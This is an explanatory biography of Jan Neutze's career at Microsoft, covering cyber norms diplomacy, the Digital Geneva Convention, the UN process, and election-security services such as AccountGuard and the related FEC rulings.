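# Jan Neutze's career in cybersecurity policy, digital diplomacy and election security at Microsoft

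## Career: law, think tanks, the United Nations and Microsoft

Jan Neutze is a German-trained lawyer who joined Microsoft in 2011 to work on cybersecurity policy and was its senior director for digital diplomacy from about 2019 to at least March 2021. In that post he led the Defending Democracy Program, which Microsoft started in spring 2018 to protect elections, campaigns and public debate from interference. Before joining Microsoft, he spent three years at United Nations Headquarters in New York, and before that he worked for two policy institutes in Washington, the Atlantic Council and the German Marshall Fund of the United States. His work at Microsoft covered rules for how governments use computer networks against one another and the defence of elections against hackers.

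### What a company's digital diplomats do

Foreign ministries often use "digital diplomacy" to mean their own activity on social media, but at Microsoft it means negotiating with governments and other bodies over how states behave in cyberspace, which others call cyber diplomacy. Jovan Kurbalija and Pavlina Ittelson, who study relations between technology firms and states, noted this confusion at a book launch summarised in Digital Watch's *Tech Diplomacy* and urged people who use either term to explain what they mean.

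Two of Neutze's colleagues, Kaja Ciglic and Nemanja Malisevic, describe the work in an interview, Microsoft's *Cyberspace and the future of global diplomacy*. Microsoft's staff meet diplomats, mostly from foreign ministries, one country at a time or in groups, and try to agree on what counts as responsible conduct online for governments and the industry. When states negotiate, a company cannot propose a treaty or ask for a change of wording, so Microsoft has to persuade a government that a position suits them both and hope that its delegates argue for it. Brad Smith, the company's president, has summed up the aim as a voice for industry and civil society, but not a vote. Malisevic adds that the work is slow, partly because some authoritarian governments are good at keeping others occupied with disputes over single paragraphs while they steer the larger outcome.

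Malisevic is fairly frank about why Microsoft pays for this work. People who trust cyberspace use it more, which helps Microsoft and its competitors do business, and many of Microsoft's customers are governments. Kurbalija and Ittelson, writing from outside the company, make the same point less charitably. They argue that a firm's diplomatic priorities follow its sources of revenue, so Meta concentrates on data protection and Microsoft on cybersecurity. A sceptic might call this work lobbying, though it arguably differs in subject because the rules under discussion would bind states and their hackers more than Microsoft. Still, the two overlap, and the job Neutze held for four years involved both.

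### From Münster to UN Headquarters

Neutze was born in Germany and studied law at the University of Münster. His English-language biographies list a J.D., the standard American law degree, which has no exact German counterpart. On a German lawyer's English CV, "J.D." usually stands for the First State Examination, which students usually take after four or five years of study. To qualify to practise, they must then complete about two years of practical training and pass a second examination. The biographies do not make clear whether Neutze took the second examination. He received a master's degree in Security Studies from Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service in 2005, according to *Dawn of a New Era*, an alumni profile from APSIA, an association of international affairs schools.

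By March 2006 Neutze was assistant director of the Atlantic Council's Transatlantic Relations program. The Council's *Transatlantic Transformation* (2006), a report on the consensus of a delegation it had convened, thanks him in its acknowledgements for managing the logistics and supervising two interns' research for a supplement. This is the only independent evidence of his career before 2011, and it shows him in an organiser's job a year or so after graduate school. Later speaker notes describe him as leading or, in other versions, managing a range of transatlantic projects at the Atlantic Council and the German Marshall Fund; "managing" fits the acknowledgement better. None of the notes dates the German Marshall Fund job or names a publication from it. If he spent three years at the UN before moving in 2011, he arrived there around 2008, so he probably worked at the Fund between 2006 and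 2008.

At the UN, Neutze worked in the Department of Political Affairs, which handles mediation and conflict prevention, and in the Secretary-General's office. According to his biographies, he led projects on counterterrorism and on either computer crime or computer security (the biographies differ), but they don't name any project or report. This experience was relevant to his next job. Microsoft was about to start arguing for rules that only states could adopt, and the UN is where states discuss such rules.

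### Redmond, Brussels and Redmond again

His first post at Microsoft was in Trustworthy Computing, a group at headquarters in Redmond, Washington, that grew out of a company-wide drive, begun in 2002, to improve the security and privacy of the firm's software. Much of that drive was engineering, but Neutze worked on public policy. Aspen Institute Kyiv's *Jan Neutze*, a speaker biography, dates this work to 2011–2013. He dealt with governments, international organisations and academics, and several of the biographies list cyber norms among his subjects. These are shared expectations, usually not legally binding, about what states or companies should and should not do with computer networks.

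In 2013 he took over cybersecurity policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. He was based in Brussels, where he "built up and managed" the company's programme and led a team of policy and technical experts, according to Personal Democracy Forum's *Jan Neutze*, a speaker page for a 2018 conference on technology and politics. In February 2013 the European Commission had published a cybersecurity strategy and proposed a directive on network and information security. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists both among the governing policy documents in its *Annual Activity Report 2015* (2016). "The digital world is borderless; efforts to harmonize cybersecurity should be too," Neutze told APSIA. That is a reasonable view about security, and common rules would also suit a company selling the same cloud services in every member state.

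Mark Smitham joined Neutze's group as a senior manager in 2016, according to his biography on the website of Bruegel, a Brussels economics institute. He came from the European Commission department responsible for communications networks, where he had worked on cloud security policy and standards. So the group's work was largely regulatory, done by people such as Smitham who knew how the EU makes its rules. But the biographies also mention strategic projects "aimed at managing geopolitical risk", which is closer to what Microsoft later called digital diplomacy.

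Neutze left the regional post in 2017. By June 2018 he was working from Redmond as head of the Cybersecurity and Democracy Team, a group of policy, legal and technical specialists whose task was to defend elections and democratic institutions against interference by hackers. His job also included promoting the Digital Geneva Convention, Microsoft's 2017 proposal for a treaty committing states not to attack civilians and civilian infrastructure through cyberspace in peacetime. On 6 and 7 June he appeared at the Personal Democracy Forum in one session on cybersecurity and the 2018 election and another on democracy and the proposed convention. It made sense to pair those two subjects, because hackers who break into political campaigns often work for governments. Norms are an attempt to restrain those governments, and security services help the campaigns in the meantime.

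Neutze next became senior director for digital diplomacy. Aspen Institute Kyiv lists this title together with the headship of the Cybersecurity and Democracy Team, so he seems to have kept his earlier job when he was promoted. The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation that advises governments on digital services, instead describes him as leading the Defending Democracy Program under the new title. Most likely, the team ran the programme.

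### Where the biographies differ

Nearly everything above about Neutze's duties comes from speaker biographies published by conferences and institutes, which Neutze or Microsoft probably supplied. The 2017 biography from the CYBERSEC Forum, a Polish security conference, describes his regional duties in a sentence that Bruegel's page also uses for Smitham, with only the name and job title changed. Agreement between such biographies is therefore weak confirmation, and their differences are more informative.

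| Biography | Post at Microsoft | Office at the UN, besides Political Affairs | Subject at the UN | Work at Trustworthy Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYBERSEC Forum, 2017 | Director of Cybersecurity Policy, EMEA | Secretary-General's policy planning staff | Cybersecurity and counterterrorism | Public policy, cloud security, norms |
| Personal Democracy Forum, 2018 | Director of Cybersecurity Policy; head of the Cybersecurity and Democracy Team | Secretary-General's Executive Office | Cybercrime and counterterrorism | Public policy, norms |
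| Aspen Institute Kyiv, undated | Senior Director, Digital Diplomacy; head of the same team | Secretary-General's Executive Office | Cybercrime and counterterrorism | Public policy, risk management, critical infrastructure |
| e-Governance Academy, undated | Senior Director for Digital Diplomacy | Secretary-General's Executive Office | Not given | Leading the company's work on cyber conflict |

The two names for the UN office are probably compatible, because planning staff can sit inside an executive office. The change from "cybersecurity" to "cybercrime" is harder to reconcile. The UN handles these subjects in separate committees, with cybercrime covering policing and criminal law, and cybersecurity covering what states do to one another. Neutze was already close to the norms debate before Microsoft hired him if "cybersecurity" is right, whereas the move was a bigger change of field if "cybercrime"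 is right. The APSIA profile has the earlier wording, but it doesn't settle the matter because it seems to come from the same original text.

The Trustworthy Computing column contains four descriptions of the same two-year job. The e-Governance Academy's note gives Neutze the largest role, "leading" the work on cyber conflict, while the 2017 and 2018 notes say only that he focused on norms among other things. People do rewrite their CVs to suit their current job, and the Academy's description is not necessarily wrong, but the plainer version is safer.

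All the biographies except the e-Governance Academy's and APSIA's also list two professional certifications, the CISSP in information security and the CIPP in privacy law.

### Advisory appointments

His best documented outside role was on ENISA's Permanent Stakeholders' Group, which advised the agency's executive director on the yearly work programme and on relations with industry, consumers and researchers. ENISA announced a term from 1 March 2015 to 1 September 2017 and said it had picked the 20 appointed members for their own expertise and merits, so the seat formally belonged to Neutze rather than Microsoft. The agency's annual report lists him as "German, Industry". Half of the 20 came from industry, with five each from academia and consumer groups, and the full group held two formal meetings in 2015. The biographies give this role and its dates correctly.

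Neutze's biographies place him on the management board of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international panel that proposed norms for states and companies. The e-Governance Academy shortens this to "board member", but he was not one of the commissioners. According to the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace*, the panel started in February 2017, published its final report in November 2019 and wound up in December 2021. The commission's report, *Advancing Cyberstability* (2019), names all the commissioners and lists Neutze only in the acknowledgements, beside Ciglic, as a contact for Microsoft. Microsoft was one of the panel's three original funders, along with the Internet Society and the Dutch foreign ministry. The chairs thank the management board without naming its members, so Neutze's seat on it, though plausible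 for a funder's representative, rests on the biographies.

According to the e-Governance Academy's note, Neutze has also served as co-chair of the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Cybersecurity and as adviser to a partnership on countering foreign influence operations at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. The note is the only source for both roles and gives no dates. The Carnegie role fits with how his work widened from hacking to disinformation, which is false or misleading material spread to deceive.

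### After March 2021

Microsoft's blog lists five posts by Neutze, dated from 6 May 2019 to 9 March 2021, all under the title of senior director for digital diplomacy. The title is less certain for the earlier posts, because blogs often print an author's latest title beside all of their work, so the promotion could have come somewhat after May 2019.

Microsoft's list of Ciglic's articles shows that she was signing posts with the same title by August 2021, five months after Neutze's last post. Her promotion does not prove that Neutze had left, because more than one person can hold the title. The interview with Ciglic and Malisevic, which was on Microsoft's site in 2026, gives it to both of them. The interview describes Ciglic as head of the company's Cybersecurity Policy and Diplomacy team and does not mention Neutze. The digital diplomacy work has continued. *Mr Michael Karimian*, a Singapore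 International Cyber Week speaker biography of another member of the digital diplomacy staff, places the staff in Microsoft's Customer Security and Trust division and adds AI security to their subjects. A search for Neutze's current position found nothing.

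## Work on rules for state conduct in cyberspace

Between 2013 and 2015 Neutze co-wrote three publications on cyber norms. The first was an article with Paul Nicholas, a Microsoft colleague, in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*. The second, a Microsoft paper published in December 2014, proposed six norms that later became the core of the company's proposal for a treaty. The third was a report for the EastWest Institute, a New York organisation that brought together officials and experts from rival powers.

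### How a cyber norm is meant to work

A government, a committee or a company proposes a norm, and states endorse it, usually in a joint statement or a UN report. Other governments and researchers compare those states' conduct with the norm. If a state violates it, others can name that state publicly, impose sanctions or stop cooperating with it. No court enforces the norm, so it works only if these political consequences are serious enough to deter violations.

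In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, the political scientist Martha Finnemore argues that states feel pressure to conform when a norm belongs to a group they identify with. Many Western states therefore feel more bound by UN norms than by those of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security body led by Russia and China.

In September 2015, the American and Chinese presidents pledged that their governments would not conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking for the benefit of their companies. Bruce McConnell, who wrote the 2015 report with Neutze, pointed out in EastWest Institute's *Cyberspace Cooperation* that neither government had ever admitted doing this, so the promise alone required them to give up nothing. Without work on compliance, he wrote, the pledge would be "merely window dressing". To support compliance, the two governments agreed to answer each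 other's requests for help with attacks, set up a hotline and hold regular high-level talks to review how well this was working. But if attacks from Chinese territory continued, the United States would still need evidence that the Chinese government was involved before it could claim a violation.

That evidence is often hard to make public. Nextgov's *Microsoft Outlines Cyber Geneva Convention Proposal* (2017) notes that intelligence officials withhold part of their case to protect sources and methods. The accused state can then deny responsibility, as Russia did over the breaches of Democratic Party organisations before the 2016 US election.

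At the UN, a series of small Groups of Governmental Experts, which decided by consensus, did the main work on norms. They recommended in 2010 that states discuss norms, and by 2015 they had agreed on a list of eleven, according to Global Partners Digital's *Unpacking GGE cyber norms* (2019). The list includes not damaging another country's critical infrastructure and not attacking its computer emergency response teams. The experts called these norms voluntary and, in a passage that Healey and Maurer (2016) quote, added that norms are not meant to prohibit anything international law otherwise allows.

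### Microsoft's six norms

Microsoft has a more direct reason to want such rules than the general business case for trust online: governments often attack one another through commercial software and online services. Microsoft's *Cybersecurity norms for nation-states and the global ICT industry* describes the company's products as "often the battlefield". Even a company that improves its security can't match the resources of a determined state.

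Microsoft's *Five Principles for Shaping Cybersecurity Norms* (2013) set out general principles for discussions of norms, among them harmonisation between countries. The 2014 paper was more specific. Its title page names four authors, Angela McKay, Neutze, Nicholas and Kevin Sullivan, without specifying what each did, and lists Kaja Ciglic among the contributors. Microsoft launched it in Berlin on 3 December 2014, at a reception during an EastWest Institute summit.

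In *International Cybersecurity Norms* (2014), McKay, Neutze and colleagues argue that the UN had concentrated on cyber war, which would be catastrophic but is unlikely, and neglected the damage states were already doing well below that threshold. To judge state operations of this kind, they consider the actor, objective, action and impact separately. An unacceptable objective rules out an operation. If the objective is acceptable, the judgment depends on how precisely the attackers can pick their target, how well they can contain the effects, and whether anyone else can reuse the weapon. By these tests, tampering with a mass-market product is much worse than exploiting custom software that only one military agency uses.

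They then propose six norms for states:

- States should not plant vulnerabilities in technology companies' products or otherwise undermine public trust in them.
- They should have a clear policy on software flaws, with a strong mandate to report them to vendors instead of stockpiling, buying, selling or exploiting them.
- They should show restraint in developing cyber weapons and make any they do develop limited, precise and not reusable.
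- They should work to stop such weapons from spreading, including to criminals and other non-state groups.
- They should limit offensive operations so as not to cause a "mass event", meaning harm to civilian systems out of all proportion to the military aim.
- They should help companies detect, contain and recover from attacks, and should not interfere with emergency response teams, which McKay and colleagues compare to medical staff at military hospitals.

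The list is modest in that it assumes governments will build and use cyber weapons. McKay and colleagues hoped that states would first make the norms politically binding and that some norms would then become customary international law, which develops from practices that states consistently follow and accept as obligatory. They wanted companies and civil society to help shape the norms, but left treaties to governments.

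The UN's expert group adopted a protection for emergency response teams the following year. This is weak evidence of Microsoft's influence, since several governments and institutes were already discussing similar ideas.

### Reporting a flaw or keeping it

Suppose an intelligence agency finds a flaw in a widely used operating system, and the vendor doesn't know about it. If the agency reports the flaw, the vendor can issue a fix, and everyone who installs it is safer, including the agency's targets. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, it can break into those targets, but hospitals and banks at home that run the same software stay exposed. Someone else may also find the flaw, or steal the agency's tool for exploiting it.

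Something very similar happened with WannaCry in May 2017. The US National Security Agency had found a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers, and had reportedly used it for more than five years. An unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. A month later, attackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computer networks in 150 countries and caused losses of up to $4 billion, according to *Cyberspace and Geopolitics* (Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues, 2020).

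Microsoft used the attack to argue for reporting flaws. The company had issued a fix in March, reportedly after a warning from the agency, so most victims either had not installed it or had versions of Windows too old to receive it. The argument is strong, because an earlier report would have given them years instead of weeks to protect themselves, but some would still have been unprotected.

The 2014 norm would not clearly have forbidden what the agency did, either. It requires a policy that favours reporting flaws. The White House announced such a policy in April 2014 but reserved the right to keep some flaws for intelligence work. McKay and colleagues praised that policy and recommended that other governments publish their own. If the reports about the agency are right, it kept the Windows flaw for almost three years while the policy was in force. A government can therefore follow the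 norm in general and still keep the flaw that matters most. WannaCry is perhaps a better argument for the norm on reusable weapons, because the attackers needed only to copy the agency's work.

McKay and colleagues had also predicted that governments would probably not commit to effective norms without a major incident. WannaCry was such an incident, but a month later the UN's expert group broke up without agreeing on a report.

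### A forum to promote norms

Neutze wrote the 2015 report *Promoting International Cyber Norms: A New Advocacy Forum*, on how to get norms accepted, with McConnell and Greg Austin, a fellow at the EastWest Institute. According to the institute's *Slowing the Cyber Arms Race*, they compared the norms emerging in five global organisations and recommended a forum to deepen agreement on emerging norms and narrow the remaining disputes. Estonia and the Netherlands had recently announced a similar plan for a "cyber norms platform". HIIG's account of the institute's September 2015 summit, *Global Cyberspace Cooperation Summit VI 2015 in New York* (2015), describes the forum as a standing body for research and advocacy that would include companies and civil society.

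The report came out of a working group on restraint in cyber armaments. The EastWest Institute's *2014-2015 Action Agenda, Global Cooperation in Cyberspace Initiative* (2015) describes the group's early work on putting civilian nuclear plants off limits to cyber attack. In 2015 the group planned to identify other national assets that deserved the same protection. Microsoft, one of the institute's financial supporters, had given the group its 2014 paper as a basis for discussion. The report was therefore less independent of Microsoft than the institute's name on the cover might suggest, although the group also had Chinese and Russian participants.

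The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, which started in 2017, looks much like the forum Neutze and his co-authors had wanted. The EastWest Institute helped run its secretariat, but it is unclear whether the 2015 report led to the commission.

### From norms to a treaty

Brad Smith proposed the Digital Geneva Convention at a security conference in San Francisco in February 2017 and presented it to Europeans a month later at the German Marshall Fund's Brussels Forum. According to Lété and Chase's *Shaping Responsible State Behavior in Cyberspace* (2018), the Fund, where Neutze had once worked, then organised private roundtables with Microsoft to find out what Europeans thought of binding rules. Neutze was promoting the proposal in public by June 2018.

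Smith's list of commitments repeated the six norms of 2014 almost word for word and added critical infrastructure to the things states should not attack. The main change was legal force, since a treaty binds the states that ratify it. Smith also wanted technology companies to make commitments of their own, and an independent organisation to investigate attacks and publish evidence of who was behind them. Such an organisation would address the weakest point in enforcing norms, but it would need information that intelligence agencies rarely release.

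In its paper on the convention, Microsoft conceded that a treaty would take political will from leaders around the world, and offered the UN's 2015 norms as a foundation. Governments have not adopted the convention. According to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, the prevailing view in Washington in about 2018 was that states would never agree on a treaty, and that any treaty they did agree on would be bad for the United States, the dominant cyber power.

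Western governments also worry that negotiations on binding rules would become negotiations on censorship. Russia had wanted a treaty since 1998, and the code of conduct it promoted with China treats foreign information as a security threat. Microsoft did not propose censorship, but a company can't control what states put into a treaty once they start drafting.

### A norm for elections

The Global Commission kept to non-binding norms. The eight in its final report of November 2019 include norms on the internet's core infrastructure, tampering with products and hijacking people's devices for attacks. Under another, states should set up a process for deciding whether to report the flaws they find or keep them secret, which turns Microsoft's 2014 proposal into an administrative procedure.

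The norm closest to Neutze's later work protects the technical systems that elections and referendums depend on. Neither states nor anyone else should carry out or back cyber operations meant to disrupt those systems, or "allow" such operations. The word "allow" would also make a state answerable for hackers it tolerates on its territory.

However, the wording is narrow. It plainly covers voter rolls and the systems that count votes. It probably does not cover hacking a party's email server and publishing the messages, as Russian hackers did to the Democrats in 2016, and it does not cover disinformation. A narrow norm is easier for states to accept, and violations are easier to recognise, but this one leaves out much of what alarmed governments after 2016.

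### States that break the norms they endorse

The Internet Governance Project thinks this approach has failed. It argues that states can easily agree to general, non-binding principles and then ignore them when their interests change. Its main example is Russia, which proposed a code condemning the use of information to undermine other states and then ran influence operations in the United States. It also points to the collapse of the UN expert group in 2017. The United States wanted clear statements about self-defence and countermeasures, but its rivals feared these would justify sanctions or military action against them.

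Ruhl and colleagues are more sympathetic to norms but also identify problems with them. Russia reportedly attacked Ukrainian critical infrastructure after the 2015 agreement, which its own expert had joined. They also find that states reveal too little about their operations for anyone to measure compliance, and that the rewards for following norms and the penalties for breaking them are unclear.

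Wolfgang Ischinger, a former German ambassador to Washington, answers the objection in his foreword to the 2014 paper. He writes that norms can't guarantee good behaviour, but they put violators on notice, and those that gradually gain acceptance can develop into a stronger framework. He is right that a broken rule can still be useful, because other governments can cite it as an agreed standard when they respond. But this helps only if they do respond and the violator cares. There is little evidence that cyber norms have restrained a major power, and a treaty wouldn't solve the problem, since states can break treaties too.

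### A company's interest in its own proposals

All six of the 2014 norms apply to states, and at least three would directly benefit a company like Microsoft, because governments would not tamper with its products, would tell it about flaws it had missed and would help it recover from attacks. McKay and colleagues advise companies to write more secure software, but only as good practice. Before writing the 2015 report with Neutze, Austin had put more weight on secure software in a paper with Sandro Gaycken, arguing that building much stronger security into products would reduce attacks more than adding defences afterwards.

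Microsoft responded by proposing norms for the industry as well. In a paper on the subject, it said companies should neither permit backdoors in their products nor withhold fixes. In 2018 it started the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a set of shared commitments by technology firms. McConnell gave another reason for including companies when he called firms like Microsoft "major cyberpowers" in the EastWest Institute's *McConnell Underlines Importance of Global Norms in Cyberspace*, since rules that ignored such firms would miss much of what happens online.

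These replies are partly convincing. Microsoft's interest doesn't make its proposals wrong, and its customers also gain when a government reports a flaw. But a vendor that already wants to be trusted gives up little by making the promises in the industry paper, and they don't make it pay for damage caused by faulty software. Even though Microsoft helped fund it, the Global Commission went further than the 2014 paper by including a norm that gives product makers a duty to reduce significant vulnerabilities.

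### The UN process in 2026

After the failure of 2017, the UN ran two groups in parallel: a new expert group backed by the United States, and an open-ended working group proposed by Russia and open to every member state. Meyer (2026) recounts in *Global Cyber Security* that a second working group finished in July 2025 and agreed to create the UN's first permanent body on the subject. The group "broke little new ground" on the norms themselves, according to a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, reposted as WiredGov's *UN Norms* (2026).

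The new body, the Global Mechanism, deals with threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for countries with fewer resources. It held its first full session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia again called for legally binding agreements. The European Union concentrated on practical cooperation, according to EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026). Before the session, Global Partners Digital (2026) warned that the Mechanism could stall, as its predecessor did, if states read its consensus rule as requiring unanimity.

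More of the effort now goes into getting states to apply the eleven existing norms. interface's *How the EU implements the UN cyber norms* describes progress as uneven. Regional organisations have begun to write their own guidance, including a checklist from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The Mechanism's thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

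## Protecting campaigns and election offices from hacking

Microsoft announced the Defending Democracy Program on 13 April 2018, about seven months before the US midterm elections. In *Announcing the Defending Democracy Program* (2018), Tom Burt, the vice president responsible for customer security, gave the program four aims: protecting campaigns from hacking, making online political advertising more transparent, helping officials find and fix threats to elections, and countering disinformation with universities and think tanks. Neutze's five blog posts deal mostly with the first aim and, to a lesser extent, the third.

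Neutze's colleagues came from both technology and politics. Ashish Jaiman, a director of technology operations, ran the AccountGuard warning service, according to Microsoft's *'It's about doing the right thing'* (2021). Ginny Badanes, the director of strategic projects, had worked for a firm that supplied technology to presidential and Senate campaigns. Ethan Chumley, a cybersecurity strategist, planned for the 2020 election. They relied on Microsoft's existing security teams to detect and clean up attacks.

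### From a phishing email to a leak

Neutze described how attacks usually unfold in *Protecting elections from cybercriminals*, a March 2021 Microsoft interview. An attack often starts with phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files, usually by email. In a hypothetical case, a staffer on a parliamentary campaign gets a message, apparently from the party's IT department, asking her to sign in again. It links to a copy of the real sign-in page, where she types her password. The attacker signs in as her from another country and copies her mailbox, then looks for an account with administrator rights, which may let him read other people's mail too. Weeks later, the most embarrassing messages appear online. Stealing private messages and publishing them to influence the public is called a hack-and-leak operation.

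The protections that Neutze announced on 9 March 2021, in Microsoft's *Expanding AccountGuard protections for high-risk customers in 31 democracies*, act at different points in this sequence. A hardware security key stops the attack earliest. The staffer plugs the key into her laptop, or taps it on her phone, when she signs in. In its phishing-resistant mode, the key works only with the web address where she registered it, so it fails on the copied page, and the attacker can't get in with the password alone. Campaigns could instead use a phone app as the second check, which is safer than a password alone but weaker than a key, because an attacker can talk someone into approving a login.

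Single sign-on gives the staffer one login for hundreds of cloud applications. Neutze presented it as secure and convenient, but by itself it does little against this attack. The campaign has one login to guard instead of a dozen, and the staffer has fewer passwords to reuse. However, a thief who gets past that login can reach everything behind it, so single sign-on needs to be used with the key.

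Conditional access lets the campaign set rules about where people sign in, on what devices and to which applications, and blocks logins that break them. In the example, it would probably block the foreign login. The attacker could easily rent a server in the right country, but he would find it harder to pass off his computer as one the campaign has registered.

If an attacker gets in anyway, time-limited privileges restrict how far he can go. Staff get administrator rights only after someone approves their request, and only for a set period, so an administrator's account that he takes over outside that period may have no special powers. This protects other people's mailboxes but not the one he has already opened, which may be all he needs if it belongs to the campaign manager.

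Volunteers and vendors come and go during a campaign, and a stranger can use a forgotten account without anyone noticing. Automatically removing the accounts of people who leave prevents this. But none of these measures helps once an attacker has copied the messages. After that, the campaign can only prepare for their publication, which requires knowing about the theft.

### Three services

AccountGuard began as a way to give such warnings. Microsoft launched it on 20 August 2018, the day it disclosed that it had disrupted an attempt by a group commonly associated with the Russian government to imitate websites of the US Senate and two nonprofits (Microsoft, 2018). Microsoft's threat analysts already tracked state hacking groups across its email services. Under AccountGuard, when they saw one of these groups attack an enrolled account, they would tell the organisation as well as the account's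 owner. Staff could also enrol their personal Outlook.com and Hotmail accounts. An attack on a volunteer's private email can be an early sign of an attack on the campaign, and analysts can see the pattern only if they look at the accounts together.

The service covered only Microsoft accounts, as Burt acknowledged at the launch. This was a serious limit because the best-known mailbox leaked in 2016, that of Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman John Podesta, was on Gmail.

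| Service and start | Who could use it | What they got | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AccountGuard, August 2018 | US candidates at all levels, parties, campaign vendors and some nonprofits, if they used Office 365; later also election officials, Congress, newsrooms, human rights groups and health care organisations | Warnings, training and, from June 2020, stronger login protection | Free |
| Microsoft 365 for Campaigns, June 2019 | US federal campaigns and national party committees; state campaigns and parties from April 2020 | Email, file sharing and office software with simplified security settings | $5 per user per month |
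| Election Security Advisors, April 2020 | US federal campaigns, state and local election officials, and their private vendors | A security check with help fixing problems, or help recovering from an attack | Below the rate for businesses |

Microsoft created Microsoft 365 for Campaigns because campaign staffers had said that secure email was too expensive and too hard to configure. Neutze announced the service in May 2019 in Microsoft's *Protecting political campaigns from hacking*. Campaigns would get the nonprofit price, a 75% discount, so one with 20 staff would pay $100 a month instead of about $400. They could also pay monthly, which suits organisations that close after election day. In a June post, Neutze wrote that some campaigns depend on "accidental administrators" who do IT on the side, and that any staffer could set up the service in under five minutes. The setup turned on a second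 login check, filters for phishing and malware, and faster security updates.

In April 2020, Neutze's *Protecting democracy, especially in a time of crisis*, published by Microsoft, introduced Election Security Advisors, a service that provided staff rather than software. The staff came from Microsoft's Detection and Response Team, which investigates attacks on large customers. They could inspect a campaign's or election office's systems before an attack, or find its cause and remove the intruder afterwards.

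AccountGuard grew from covering more than 36,000 email accounts in 26 countries in May 2019 to more than 90,000 in 29 countries by April 2020. In June 2020, in Microsoft's *New tools to secure democracy* (2020), Neutze added the login protections for American members, along with ten free hardware keys per organisation and up to 40 more at half price. The March 2021 expansion brought the protections to all 31 democracies where AccountGuard was available, with up to 25,000 free keys donated by their manufacturer, Yubico. There was less than one free key for every three accounts AccountGuard had covered a year earlier, so campaigns would have had to choose who needed one most.

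### When a discount counts as a donation

US law bars corporations from giving federal candidates money or anything else of value, and a free service can count as a gift. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) received Microsoft's request for an opinion on AccountGuard the day after the launch. In its *Advisory Opinion 2018-11* (2018), the FEC approved the service because Microsoft had business reasons to offer it. The company's reputation would suffer if hackers broke into campaigns' accounts, and it would collect "highly valuable" data about threats. A wish for goodwill alone would not have been enough to make the service legal.

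The 2019 ruling concerned Defending Digital Campaigns, a nonprofit whose first directors included Robby Mook and Matt Rhoades, former managers of a Democratic and a Republican presidential campaign. The group wanted to pass on free or cheap security products and training from companies such as Microsoft and Google. The commission agreed on 21 May 2019. FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2018-12* (2019) explains that foreigners may not spend money in connection with American elections, and that a foreign cyberattack can break that rule. Because hackers abroad are difficult to prosecute, the commissioners reasoned that enforcing the ban also required defences at home.

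They required the nonprofit to refuse foreign donations, publish the donations it received and offer help by neutral criteria. National party committees qualified for help, as did House candidates who had raised $50,000, Senate candidates who had raised $100,000, congressional candidates on the general election ballot, and presidential candidates polling above 5%. According to the FEC's summary of the ruling, *AO 2018-12* (2019), a material decline in the foreign threat would affect whether the permission still applied. Neutze used this arrangement in June 2020, when campaigns got the new login protections through Defending Digital Campaigns.

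The Campaign Legal Center, a group that works on campaign finance law, supported protecting candidates but had objected to an earlier draft of the ruling. In its *Comments on Advisory Opinion Request 2018-12, Draft A* (2018), it accused the commission of "improperly and dangerously bending the law". The objection seems to apply to the final ruling as well, which relies on "unusual and exigent circumstances". According to Roll Call's *Campaigns, Parties Can Accept Free Service From Microsoft, FEC Says* (2018), the group had also pointed out that technology companies were offering cheap services to lawmakers who could regulate them. These services could earn a company the gratitude of both parties, even if neutral criteria keep it from favouring either one.

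In July 2019 the commission allowed security companies to offer discounts directly to candidates if others could get the same ones, according to The Washington Times (2019). In April 2020 state rules still prevented Microsoft from offering AccountGuard to state election departments, or the campaign package, in six states, including Illinois and Wisconsin. Neutze complained that law or regulation, rather than technical capability, often prevented Microsoft from helping. He was right, but many such rules exist to keep companies from giving things to politicians and officials.

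### Election offices in 2020

Microsoft didn't know at first which of its customers were election offices. Anyone can rent computing power from Azure, its cloud service, without speaking to the company, and many voter registration sites run on it. *Keeping your vote safe and secure*, a Microsoft feature from June 2021, describes how the team asked colleagues, software vendors and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, for help. The team identified more than 2,000 customers doing election work and gave several of them detailed audits. Such an audit might find that an office reports results from a single server, which could fail under election-day traffic even if nobody attacked it.

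The team also searched criminal marketplaces for stolen passwords. Most of those it found were old and useless, but one was the login of a prominent government employee working on elections in a battleground state. Microsoft's staff verified it, reached the state's chief information officer and dealt with the problem within an hour. In summer 2020 they learned of a fake voter registration site being promoted through search engines and social media. They worked with Bing and LinkedIn to limit its spread, and the site's details were later added to Outlook's spam filters.

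Microsoft, CISA and the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, ran online training for election officials in 40 states on problems such as broken voting machines and ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Microsoft also warned state and local governments to install the fix for ZeroLogon, a flaw that let intruders gain wider access to a network, but some were slow to do so and remained at risk.

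In his April 2020 post, Neutze also urged governments to require paper records of votes, audit results after elections and provide steady federal funding. He also recommended verifiable voting, which Microsoft's free ElectionGuard software supports. ElectionGuard encrypts ballots so that voters can confirm their votes were counted and anyone can check the total without seeing individual votes. Burt announced it in May 2019, and officials first tried it in Fulton, Wisconsin, in February 2020.

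### Evidence that it worked

As his main figure for the login protections, Neutze reported that organisations using them in the American pilot improved their Microsoft Identity Protection Security Score by 18%. The score is Microsoft's automated assessment of how well an organisation could withstand threats. Turning on stronger login checks ought to raise it, so the gain shows that campaigns used the tools but not how many attacks the tools prevented. Neutze did not say how many organisations the figure covered or compare them with campaigns outside the pilot.

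The "hundreds" of warnings that AccountGuard had sent by May 2019 have a similar limitation. They are good evidence that governments were targeting these accounts, and each gave the recipient a chance to react. But how much they helped is hard to judge without knowing how many attackers had already got in.

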